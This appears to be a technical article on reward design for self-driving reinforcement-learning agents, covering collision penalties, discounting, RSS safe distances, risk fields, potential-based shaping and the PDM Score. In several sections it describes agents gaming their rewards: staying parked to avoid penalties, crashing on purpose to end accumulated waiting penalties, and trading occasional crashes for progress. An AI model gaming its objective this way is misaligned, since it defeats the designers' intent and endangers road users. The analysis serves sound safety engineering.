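A quicker way to find the break-even distance between crashes is to divide the crash penalty by the reward per kilometre. The agent gains 5 points per kilometre and loses 2 per crash, so it breaks even at one crash every 2/5 = 0.4 km. Trip length does not matter as long as the reward for progress is constant per kilometre. At 50 km/h the same method gives 0.66 km. Including the small rewards for moving and lane position lowers either figure by 5 to 10%.

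By this measure, the reward is laxer than LeTS-Drive's, but the trained agents don't crash every 400 metres. The indifference point only compares driving with parking. An agent that has learned to drive can usually avoid a crash while losing almost no progress, so even a small penalty is enough. Gigaflow's most cautious agents lose 4 points for a crash at 10 m/s and earn 1 point per waypoint, yet they averaged over 3 million km between incidents in simulation.

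The size of the penalty still matters. C varied between vehicles, so the Tartu training records can be used to compare the effects of different penalties. About 19% of vehicle pairs would include at least one vehicle with a C below 0.1, but 49% of collisions involved such a vehicle. Both vehicles had a C below 0.1 in 1% of pairs but 8% of collisions. Hitting the road edge had a separate coefficient, and raising it above about 0.25 made no further difference. The team suggests that an agent has little to gain from hitting the edge, so a modest penalty is enough to deter it.

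A low collision penalty does the most harm where driving cautiously takes more time. An agent that maximises its average return accepts an extra chance of a crash if that chance multiplied by the penalty is less than the reward it gains. The Tartu agent earns 0.05 points per second and loses 2 for a crash at 10 m/s, so it would accept up to a 2.5% chance of a crash to save one second, before counting any rewards it loses afterwards. Chances to save time by risking a crash may be rare in ordinary traffic, but they are constant on a street with hidden pedestrians.

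### How discounting changes the price

Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations, although most of the designers they surveyed used it. With discounting, the weight of a crash far in the future depends on both the discount factor γ and the length of a time step.

| Training setup | Discount factor | Step | Weight of a crash 2 s away | Weight of a crash 10 s away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
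| CIRL (2018) | 0.9 | 0.1 s | 12% | 0.003% |
| Common setting | 0.99 | 0.1 s | 82% | 37% |
| A 2019 agent for roundabouts | 0.99 | 0.4 s | 95% | 78% |
| Gigaflow | 0.999 | 0.3 s | 99% | 97% |

If progress and crashes are spread evenly over a drive, discounting shrinks both equally and the break-even point with parking stays the same. Discounting matters when the gain comes before the crash. Suppose an agent can earn 1 extra point now by taking a gap in traffic, but doing so raises the chance of a 150-point crash ten seconds later by one percentage point. Without discounting, the added expected penalty is 1.5 points, so the agent should not take the gap. At the common discount setting, it is 0.55 points, so the agent takes the gap.

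Dividing the penalty by 0.37 would fix this case but make others wrong, because the penalty for a crash one step away would then be 2.7 times too large. A designer who wants the agent to account for crashes ten seconds ahead needs a higher discount factor or longer steps.

The discount factor also changes how much an agent loses in a crash that ends the run, because it determines the value of the progress the agent would have made afterwards. If an agent earns 0.05 points per second, as in Tartu, the rest of a very long drive is worth 0.5 points at the common setting and 15 points at Gigaflow's. An agent that crashes with a penalty of 2 points therefore loses 2.5 points in the first case and 17 in the second. In a design like *AXE*, where the loss of future reward is the main deterrent, a designer who changes the discount factor to make training faster also changes how much risk the agent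 will take.

Waiting also lowers the agent's return more, because it delays all later rewards. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in their simulator to ten seconds, so that agents with a high penalty for running a red light would never gain by doing it. They also gave the agent a tiny penalty for each moment it was moving, but none while it stood still.

### The agent that refuses to move

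A designer could set K to 50,000 to prevent the many crashes that low penalties allow, but the usual objection is that the agent would learn to stay parked. Early in training, the policy crashes almost every time it sets off, so nearly every attempt loses 50,000 points, while standing still loses none. Not driving is therefore the correct choice for this policy. But an agent that has stopped driving gets no more practice, so it may never learn to drive safely, even if it could have.

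Knox and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, as it does for the end-to-end models that begin with imitation. This alone may not be enough when the penalty is high. A starting policy that crashes once per 2,000 km scores better driving than parked only if K is below about 200. With K at 50,000, it would score better parked, although training might improve its driving before it learned to stay parked.

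Their other answer is to start with a small penalty and raise it as the policy improves. For the 10 km trip, a policy that manages m kilometres per collision does better driving than parked as long as

$$K < \frac{m}{10} - 0.5$$

K can be just under 1,000 for a policy at 10,000 km per collision, and nearly 10,000 for one at 100,000 km. The designer fixes the final penalty in advance according to how safe the car should be, and treats the lower penalties as temporary help with learning. Once the penalty reaches its final value, the reward is the intended one. This seems the better of the two answers, and it also works with a good starting policy.

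Gigaflow's random penalties may have a similar effect, although its developers introduced them to make the traffic more varied. All the agents share one neural network, which receives each agent's penalty as an input. Agents with low penalties have little incentive to stop driving, and what the network learns from them can also help agents with high penalties.

Very high penalties create two further problems that neither answer solves. The first is unavoidable collisions, which matter little when penalties are small. If simulated drivers hit even a perfect driver once per 10,000 km, any K above 1,000 makes staying parked the best policy, and more training won't change that. The designer would have to fix the simulated traffic or excuse those crashes after all.

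The other problem is noise. With K at 50,000 and one crash per 500,000 km, a 10 km trip returns 1 point almost every time and −50,000 about once in 50,000 trips. The average is close to zero, but the standard deviation is about 224 points, so measuring the average to within 0.1 points (one standard error) would take about 5 million trips, or 50 million km. Gigaflow can simulate 7.2 million km per hour, so one measurement would take about seven hours, and training compares policies repeatedly. This is a good reason to handle the rarest crashes with a limit outside the reward.

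Whatever the penalty, it helps to measure how much the agent drives, because a policy can avoid danger by stopping. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) tracks average speed alongside the collision rate to detect such policies.

### Pricing harm in money

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring reward in money, as the change in expected net profit for everyone the drive affects, including pedestrians and other drivers. Time, fuel, repairs and injuries would then be measured in the same unit, so the designer would no longer have to invent weights for them.

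For deaths, governments already use a *value of statistical life*, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of a million people would pay $11.60 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. The department updates it, so a designer should use the latest figure, which would change the penalties below in proportion.

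Combining the 2020 figure with the injury-risk curves and counting only deaths gives a penalty of about $21,000 for hitting a pedestrian at 5 m/s and $1.5 million at 15 m/s.

Suppose a car is about to pass 100 metres of parked vehicles, and somebody might step out. Passing at 5 m/s instead of 15 m/s takes about 13 seconds longer. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (an invented figure), the delay costs 7 cents. If the slower car could always stop in time, slowing down is worth it whenever the chance of hitting someone at the higher speed is more than about one in 20 million. Under the Tartu reward, the agent loses about 0.67 points for the same delay and 2.5 for a crash at 15 m/s. If the crash penalty also applied to pedestrians, the agent would slow down only if the chance of hitting someone were above 27%. That threshold would be somewhat lower if the crash also ended the agent's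 run.

So a penalty set in dollars can make an agent very careful, but it looks much less strict as a test of whether to drive at all. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 more than staying parked, one death offsets the gain from 580,000 trips, and driving breaks even at one death per 5.8 million km. The European Commission's indicative criterion, equivalent to about one death per 500 million km, is 86 times stricter. An agent trained with dollar penalties might well end up far safer than its break-even point, as Gigaflow did, but the price alone doesn't guarantee it.

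The value of statistical life also raises ethical objections. It describes how people treat small risks to themselves, not a price at which anyone would agree to be killed, so it fits badly once a crash with a particular person is nearly certain. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so a company that measured it separately for each district would get a lower penalty for killing people in poor ones. A designer should probably insist on a single national value, which avoids this problem.

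The injury curves create a similar problem with age. At 15 m/s, Monfort and Mueller's full formula gives an average 25-year-old about a 51% chance of serious injury or death and an average 75-year-old about 82%. Penalties based on this formula would make the agent more likely to hit the younger person. Valuing people by the years they have left would have the opposite effect. Using the average risk for everyone is less accurate, but it keeps the agent from choosing between people by age.

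A more basic objection is that adding up money ignores who gains and who gets hurt. The passenger saves the 13 seconds and the pedestrian bears the risk, usually without being asked or paid. Koopman and Widen's imagined fleet, which halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, would show a large profit. The result also depends on whose costs are included. Knox and colleagues include all stakeholders, but a company that counted only its own costs would price a death at the compensation, fines and lost business it expected.

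The best argument for using money is that any finite penalty already puts a price on harm. If time is worth $20 an hour, the Tartu agent's 0.05 points per second make a point worth about 11 cents, so a crash at 10 m/s costs 22 cents. The team chose its weights to train agents, not to value harm, but the agents still learn from that exchange rate. Converting points into dollars lets other people see the price and dispute it. Anyone who thinks saved time can never justify a death will object to the points as much as to the dollars, and would have to take deaths out of the sum.

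## Scoring danger before a collision happens

A collision penalty, however high, applies only when the agent hits something. If two cars pass a cyclist at the same speed, one leaving 1.5 metres and the other 10 centimetres, both earn the same reward as long as neither touches the cyclist. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise collision-only rewards for this in their 2024 review. A policy that leaves 10 centimetres does score worse on average if the simulated cyclists sometimes wobble, because it will eventually hit one, but the agent may need a very long time in training to learn this.

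Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, show that a collision penalty high enough to deter crashes makes the return noisier as crashes get rarer. In their setup, a drive without an accident returns between −1 and 1, and a drive with one returns −r. If an accident has probability p, r must be much larger than 1/p to deter it. The variance of the return grows with pr², so it is also much larger than 1/p. If a policy crashes once in 50,000 drives, about 98% of training batches of 1,000 drives contain no crash, so they provide no evidence that leaving less room is worse.

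Many designers therefore add a signal that measures danger at every step. *RefineDrive* (2026) does this for a driving model whose candidate paths must pass yes-or-no safety checks. Those checks don't measure how badly an unsafe path fails or how much room a safe one leaves, so the method adds a score that is higher when the safety margin is wider or a violation comes later. The score counts for less once a path passes the checks, which weakens the incentive to keep widening the margin.

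### Distance, headway and time to collision

The simplest signal is the distance d to the vehicle ahead. It ignores speed, although a gap of 5 metres is normal in a queue and alarming on a motorway. *Time headway* corrects for this by dividing the distance by the car's own speed $v_r$:

$$h = \frac{d}{v_r}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a gap of 40 metres is a headway of 2 seconds. For lane changes, *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) assigns its agent a cost when the headway for a vehicle in front or behind, in the current or target lane, falls below a threshold.

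*Time to collision* (TTC) divides the distance by the closing speed instead, where $v_f$ is the speed of the vehicle in front:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_r - v_f} \quad \text{if } v_r > v_f, \text{ otherwise infinite}$$

If the car in front is travelling at 15 m/s, the same 40-metre gap gives a TTC of 8 seconds. Code that calculates TTC has to avoid dividing by zero, so *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) never lets the closing speed fall below a small constant.

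A reward usually penalises TTC only when it falls below some threshold. According to the 2024 review, the penalty can be a constant or the inverse of TTC. With a threshold of 4 seconds, a penalty of 1/TTC starts at 0.25 points and rises to 1 point at one second and 10 points at a tenth of a second. With a constant penalty, an agent would gain nothing by increasing its TTC slightly if it stayed below the threshold.

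The review favors TTC over headway because a small TTC is typical of situations that need an immediate response, while a small headway may be harmless. However, in the European Commission's comparison on recordings of American drivers, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving slightly better than TTC did.

TTC also doesn't show how bad the crash would be. *BAP-SRL* (2026) estimates the probability of a collision from TTC and multiplies it by how much the crash would change the speed of the agent's car. This is close to ISO's idea of risk, and it distinguishes a likely bump in a car park from a likely crash at 80 km/h.

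A more serious weakness is that TTC assumes both vehicles will keep their present speed. Suppose the agent is driving 5 metres behind another car, both at 20 m/s. The closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and the agent gets no penalty. If the other car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the agent takes a second to react, they collide about 1.1 seconds after the braking starts.

### The RSS safe distance

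Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from what the car in front could do, and asks how much room the car behind would need. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

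$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake,min}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{brake,max}}}\right]_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula has four parameters besides the two speeds:

- ρ is the response time of the car behind.
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the hardest it might accelerate during that time.
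- $a_{\text{brake,min}}$ is the least braking it will apply afterwards.
- $a_{\text{brake,max}}$ is the hardest the car in front is assumed to brake.

In this example, one car follows another, both at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 1 second to respond, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 20 metres during the response time, plus 1 metre from accelerating, then needs another 60.5 metres to stop from 22 m/s. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, so a gap of 5 metres is 51.5 metres too short.

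The headway here, a quarter of a second, would also have been short enough to signal danger in this gap. RSS improves on headway by including the speed of the vehicle in front. If that vehicle is stationary, the safe distance rises from 56.5 to 81.5 metres, while the headway for any given gap stays the same. RSS also adapts to speed, unlike a fixed TTC threshold. For a stationary obstacle, the RSS distance corresponds to a TTC of 4.1 seconds at 20 m/s and 2.9 seconds at 10 m/s.

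RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only if both the lengthwise and the sideways distance are too short. This matters most for oncoming traffic, where the lengthwise distance has to cover both cars' stopping distances. With the same parameters for both cars at 20 m/s, this distance is 163 metres, so without the sideways condition nearly every oncoming car on an ordinary road would count as a danger.

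When a situation becomes dangerous, RSS requires a *proper response*. The car behind may do anything during the response time except accelerate harder than the assumed maximum. It must then brake at $a_{\text{brake,min}}$ or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped.

### What the proof covers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always makes the proper response never hits the car in front. While the distance is safe, the cars cannot be touching. When it stops being safe, the car behind still has just enough room to respond and stop, even if the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. So no collision can happen before the distance is safe again or the car behind has stopped, and the same reasoning then applies to the next dangerous moment. If every driver followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

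This is a much stronger claim than a low crash count in a simulator, but it assumes that the car in front will not brake harder than 8 m/s² or reverse, and that the car behind can brake at 4 m/s² on whatever surface it is driving on. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), a largely sympathetic introduction to the method, lists open problems that include overly conservative rules, driving scenarios that no rule covers yet, and errors in perception.

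The criticism that this distance is too cautious is partly justified. At 20 m/s, 56.5 metres is a headway of 2.8 seconds, while drivers commonly learn to leave two. In dense traffic another car will soon move into a gap that size, and the agent then has to brake to open a new one. Hasuo suggests allowing more kinds of proper response, since a car that may swerve as well as brake needs less room.

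How cautious the rule is depends on its parameters. The table gives the safe distance for two cars at 20 m/s.

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| The example above | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 34.1 m |
| Own braking of at least 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| The car in front could stop instantly | 81.5 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that more pessimistic assumptions make RSS hold in more real situations but also make the driving more defensive. They think regulators should set the assumed values. IEEE 2846 does not specify them, so a designer who uses RSS today has to choose them.

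Perception errors matter less for a reward computed in simulation than for a car on the road. If a car overestimates the speed of the vehicle in front by 2 m/s, it calculates a safe distance of 51.25 metres, about 5 metres too short. A simulator has the true speeds, so it can compute the penalty correctly even when the agent's sensors are wrong.

A bigger problem for reward designers is that the proof doesn't cover a policy that is only penalized for breaking the rule. It assumes the car always makes the proper response, but an agent may earn more total reward by staying close and accepting the penalty. To keep the guarantee, engineers have to enforce the rule, for example by using RSS to filter the agent's actions.

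### RSS as a graded penalty

The simplest way to turn RSS into a score is to take the margin, the actual gap minus the safe distance, which is −51.5 metres in the example. Hasuo describes this as a safety metric, along with a variant that checks whether the car made a proper response when it needed to. The variant would suit a reward better when the agent is not at fault. If another driver cuts in 20 metres ahead, the margin becomes negative, and a penalty based on the margin alone continues even while the agent is braking correctly.

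*PALCAS* (2026), a system that advises connected cars on lane changes, adds together a longitudinal and a lateral RSS term in its reward. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too short, so this sum could penalize an agent when only one is too short, which RSS treats as safe.

When Abouelazm and colleagues wrote their 2024 review, they knew of no reinforcement learning method that used RSS. Their own reward, in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, followed in 2025. For each nearby vehicle or obstacle, it computes two clearances. One is fixed at 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways, to represent the room that drivers normally leave. The other is the RSS distance at the current speeds, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and possible acceleration of 6 m/s². In slightly simplified notation, each clearance becomes a penalty through the same formula:

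$$P_{\text{risk}} = \left[\left(\frac{g_x}{r_x}\right)^{P_x} + \left(\frac{g_y}{r_y}\right)^{P_y} + 1\right]^{-4}$$

Here $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the lengthwise and sideways gaps between the two bodies, and $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the desired clearances. The exponents $P_x$ and $P_y$ are 2 or 4, and the direction that matters more gets the higher value. When one car follows another, that is the lengthwise direction.

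If the desired clearance were the 56.5 metres from the earlier example and the cars were directly in line, the penalty would be almost 1 at a gap of 5 metres, 0.78 at half the clearance, 0.06 at the full clearance and less than 0.001 beyond 85 metres. Every metre the agent drops back therefore reduces the penalty, and most of the reduction comes between half the clearance and the full clearance. The desired clearance also shrinks as the cars slow down, so the penalty for waiting behind a stopped vehicle is small.

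For crossing traffic, the reward replaces the RSS distance with a version of TTC. This version models each vehicle as a circle around it and computes the time until the circles would touch if both vehicles accelerated towards each other. The penalty is zero at 7 seconds or more and rises logarithmically to 1 as the time falls to 0.7 seconds.

The fixed and speed-dependent penalties each have a weight of 0.5, and only the most dangerous road user counts. The risk penalty can therefore reach 1 point per step, the same as the maximum reward for progress. A crash ends the run and carries a penalty of 25 to 50 points, depending on speed.

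Abouelazm and colleagues tested the reward in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. The agent received images from a front camera and data from a laser scanner, and chose a target speed and a position in the lane. Its top speed was 6 m/s (about 22 km/h). They trained it on seven junctions and tested it on three others. The two baselines used the same network, training time and reward parameters, but left out the risk term. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles in the scene as a share of the maximum.

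| Traffic density | Reward | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rules and progress | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | Also driving style and comfort | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | Also risk | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | Rules and progress | 26.6% | 55.6% | 17.7% |
| 0.75 | Also driving style and comfort | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | Also risk | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
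| 1.0 | Rules and progress | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| 1.0 | Also driving style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | Also risk | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

The paper's reported 21% average reduction in collisions is in percentage points against the baseline with style and comfort, which is a relative drop of about two fifths. The agent's average speed rose slightly at the lowest density and fell by only 4 to 5% at the highest, so it did not achieve the reduction by driving very slowly.

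But some of the avoided collisions became departures from the road. At the highest density, collisions fell by 24 percentage points while departures rose by 13, so the success rate improved by only 12. The paper calls this a necessary trade-off. That seems generous, because a real car that leaves the road to avoid another vehicle may hit someone on the pavement, and the test had no pedestrians. The penalty for leaving the road was already 50 points, the same as for a crash at top speed, so its size alone doesn't explain the result.

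The experiment also provides limited evidence about RSS. Much of the danger at a junction comes from crossing vehicles, which the reward scores with TTC, and no test separated the effects of RSS and TTC. There is a good case for adding some graded warning, but whether RSS makes a better one than a well-designed TTC term remains open.

### Risk fields

The ellipse around each vehicle is a small example of a *risk field*, which assigns a level of danger to every point on the road around the car. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) traces the approach to models of human driving in which vehicles and road edges repel the driver like magnets. A field can combine the danger from many road users, while TTC and RSS compare the car with one at a time.

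Liu uses a risk field in a 2026 training reward. The danger that vehicle i creates at a given point is

$$R_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)(1 + \lambda\,\Delta v_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from that point to the vehicle, σ sets how far the danger spreads, $\Delta v_i$ is the relative speed and λ is its weight. The full field adds terms for lane position, road edges and comfort. The reward samples the field around the car or along its planned path and subtracts the result, together with separate penalties for lane deviation, jerk, collisions and leaving the road.

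The two cars 5 metres apart have a relative speed of zero, so the obstacle term in this formula has the same value at 20 m/s as in a stationary queue. With the parameters from the worked example, the RSS distance is 1.5 metres in the queue and 56.5 metres at 20 m/s. Unlike TTC, Liu's term gives some penalty, but setting σ high enough for motorways would make the agent leave very large gaps in a traffic jam.

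The reward also penalises lane deviation and discomfort twice, once inside the field and once directly. Knox and colleagues list such redundant terms among their warning signs because they make it hard to tell how much each outcome counts. Liu compares the method with several standard learning algorithms and with versions that lack the risk term or the risk-based choice of scenarios. In the training curves, the full method does better on success rate, route completion and speed, but Liu gives no collision figures to compare with those of Abouelazm and colleagues. Liu acknowledges that the results depend on how well engineers calibrate the field.

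Risk fields have a clearer advantage where the agent can't see. TTC can't be calculated for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, because the agent can't measure the pedestrian's distance or speed. *DRIFT* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) adds risk to the areas hidden behind large vehicles, lets it spread and move with the traffic, and clears it when the view opens up. On recorded traffic, the field gave warning about 0.6 seconds before a hazardous event, compared with 0.4 seconds or less for two other fields that change over time. *DRIFT* does not use the field as a reward, but a designer could use it to penalise passing a parked van too fast, even if nobody steps out.

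The 2026 survey reports that drivers overestimate the risk from vehicles on a collision course with them and underestimate it from vehicles in adjacent lanes. An agent trained on a field calibrated to what human drivers find frightening would learn the same bias.

### When the warning becomes the goal

All of these signals are forms of *reward shaping* if the designer adds them to guide learning and doesn't value them for themselves. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed, and arguably in two more. The shaping encouraged agents to keep near the lane centre, overtake, avoid changing lanes, stay far from other vehicles or steer straight. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied in detail. None of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping might change what the agent learns.

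A penalty for changing lanes also discourages an agent from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The Tartu reward gives about 0.05 points per second for progress. If a designer added a bonus of 0.1 points for every second with a safe time to collision (TTC), a parked car would earn 0.1 points per second. A moving car would earn more only if its TTC were safe more than half the time, so in dense traffic the agent may do best by staying parked.

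Penalties have the opposite flaw, because an agent can stop them by crashing if the crash ends the run. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an agent that drives into an obstacle because the accumulated penalty for waiting is larger than the penalty for crashing. A risk penalty applied at every step could also lead an agent stuck in a tight space to crash.

*Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) includes predicted risk in the reward. Because vehicles were braking abruptly and waiting inside the junction, the paper counts any vehicle moving slower than 0.1 m/s there as having collided. This gets traffic moving, but it also penalises a car that stops inside the junction for a pedestrian.

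Reward shaping remains popular because it often works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that it can leave an agent following slow vehicles indefinitely, but still considers it an effective option until a better method is found.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids these traps. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds to each step's reward

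$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s is the state before the step, s′ the state after it and γ the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves to a lower one. Over a whole drive, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the drive ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the drive began, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, may favor a policy that was worse under the original reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

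A safety signal fits this form if it depends only on the state, as distance, TTC and the RSS margin do. If the potential is minus the risk penalty from *Balancing Progress and Safety* and there is no discounting, an agent that closes from 56.5 metres to 5 metres goes from a potential of −0.06 to almost −1 and loses 0.94 points. It gets this feedback immediately, without having to crash. When it drops back to 56.5 metres, it regains the 0.94 points. Staying at 5 metres doesn't change its score, and repeatedly closing in and dropping back produces no net change.

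If the agent crashes from 5 metres, the run ends, the potential returns to zero and the agent gets its point back, so the collision penalty alone has to deter the crash. Leaving the potential at −1 after a crash effectively raises the collision penalty, and a designer who wants a higher penalty should set it explicitly.

*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing driving systems, uses this kind of shaping to train a predictor of future collisions. On long stretches without a crash, the predictor had too little to learn from and its estimates drifted. Adding a potential gave it a training signal at every frame without changing what it was meant to predict. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021) builds a potential from a list of driving requirements that ranks safety first.

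The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, which training rarely finds. A poor potential can still slow learning or leave the agent with bad behavior when training stops. Any flaws in the original reward also remain, such as a collision penalty that is too low.

This kind of shaping also does not lower the agent's total reward for a near miss. A car that passes a cyclist at 10 centimetres loses points as it approaches and recovers them as it pulls away, so its total is the same as for a wide pass. This is the right result if a close pass is only a sign that a crash is becoming more likely. But the cyclist may have been frightened or forced to swerve, and the simulator may make cyclists steadier than they really are. To account for this, a designer has to penalize close passes in the true reward. The risk penalty of Abouelazm and colleagues does this in practice, since the agent never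 recovers the points it loses at each step. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping separately and reporting the return for each, which would show whether an agent is driving better or only collecting more shaping reward.

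## Combining safety with progress, comfort and traffic rules

Most driving rewards have terms for progress, comfort and traffic rules, as well as a collision penalty and perhaps a warning signal. These terms often conflict. Braking hard for a pedestrian is uncomfortable, and waiting behind a parked van brings no progress. A designer can settle such conflicts by adding the terms together, letting a safety failure cancel all the other terms, or ranking them.

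### Weighted sums

The usual method gives each term a weight and adds them up:

$$r = w_s r_s + w_p r_p + w_c r_c + w_t r_t$$

The reward function's four terms score safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most published reward functions add these terms without weights, which is the same as setting every weight to 1.

The weights in a reward function determine how much of one objective the agent will give up for another. Suppose a crash subtracts 100 points, a hard stop subtracts 5, and each metre of progress adds 0.1. A crash is then as bad as twenty hard stops or the loss of a kilometre of progress. The agent will accept up to a 5% chance of a crash to avoid one hard stop, and up to a 10% chance to gain 100 metres. Raising the crash penalty to 10,000 points lowers these figures to 0.05% and 0.1%. Any finite penalty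 leaves them above zero, so the agent will still accept any risk of a crash in return for enough progress.

That alone is a weak objection, since everyone who drives accepts some risk to get somewhere. A more practical problem is that the same weights have to work everywhere. A penalty for hard braking that gives a smooth ride on a motorway may cause late braking outside a school. According to the review, some designers change the reward values to suit the situation, but this takes a lot of expert knowledge and becomes unmanageable as the number of situations grows. Others learn the weights from recorded human driving, which requires a lot of computation and varied data.

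The rate at which a reward function trades one goal for another can also change without the designer intending it. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) turns parts of the UK Highway Code into three automatic checks, covering speed, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. An action scores +1 for each check it satisfies and −1 for each it violates. The reward averages the checks that apply, adds a bonus of 0.05 times the share satisfied, and subtracts a penalty for departing from an expert driver's action.

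If the agent fails to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing, the failure lowers the rule reward by 2.05 points when only the priority check applies, but by only 0.68 when the other two checks also apply and the agent satisfies both. The penalty for ignoring the pedestrian is therefore smaller when the agent is also correctly following a car ahead.

Reinforcement learning still raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6% in the best version, which never violated the priority check in the test samples. But Dagda and colleagues scored single actions on recorded simulator data, so the test does not show how the agent would drive a whole route.

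### The PDM Score

A *gated score* multiplies the other terms by a safety term that falls to zero when something goes badly wrong. The best-known example in driving is the PDM Score (PDMS), from a benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced for testing planners on recorded traffic. The planner sees one moment of a real drive and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while everyone else does what they did in the recording. The score is

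$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC, drivable-area compliance | 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| EP, progress | From 0 to 1, relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve |
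| TTC, time to collision | 0 if it ever falls below a threshold, otherwise 1 |
| C, comfort | Depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within set limits |

A safe, comfortable path with 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 0.92. If the same path hits a cyclist, the gate sets its score to 0, so progress cannot offset a crash within one scene. The rest of the score is still a weighted sum, in which failing the time-to-collision check lowers the score as much as making no progress.

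*NAVSIM* defends the weights by noting that the top three entries in a 2024 competition kept their places when all the weights were equal. This is decent evidence for a metric that ranks finished planners, but it is little evidence of what a planner would learn if trained on the score, as many teams now do.

Training maximises the average over many scenes, and on average the gate does trade. Suppose one policy never crashes and scores 0.90 in every scene. Another crashes in 1% of scenes and scores 0.92 in the rest, so its average is

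$$0.99 \times 0.92 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.911$$

The policy that crashes scores higher as long as it crashes in fewer than about 2.2% of scenes. Only 4.8 percentage points more progress gives a policy an advantage of 0.02. Each scene lasts four seconds, so a policy that crashes in 1% of them crashes on average once every 400 seconds, or less than seven minutes of driving. The benchmark's scenes are, however, harder than ordinary traffic.

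When scores are averaged this way, the gate amounts to a collision penalty of 0.92 points, which is not large. A parked car that nobody is about to hit scores 7/12 for safety margin and comfort, so driving and parking score the same when driving leads to a crash in about 37% of scenes.

### How GRPO trains on the score

Many teams train on PDMS with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several plans for the same scene. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FocusDrive*, use it on a model that reads camera images and writes out its reasoning and a path. The model first learns from annotated driving data. It then produces a group of G plans for each scene, and each plan's PDMS becomes its reward $r_i$. The *advantage* of a plan is

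$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation, and δ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A further penalty keeps the model close to what it learned from the annotated data. The method needs no second network to estimate how good a situation is, and if every plan in a group scores the same, the scene has no effect apart from that penalty.

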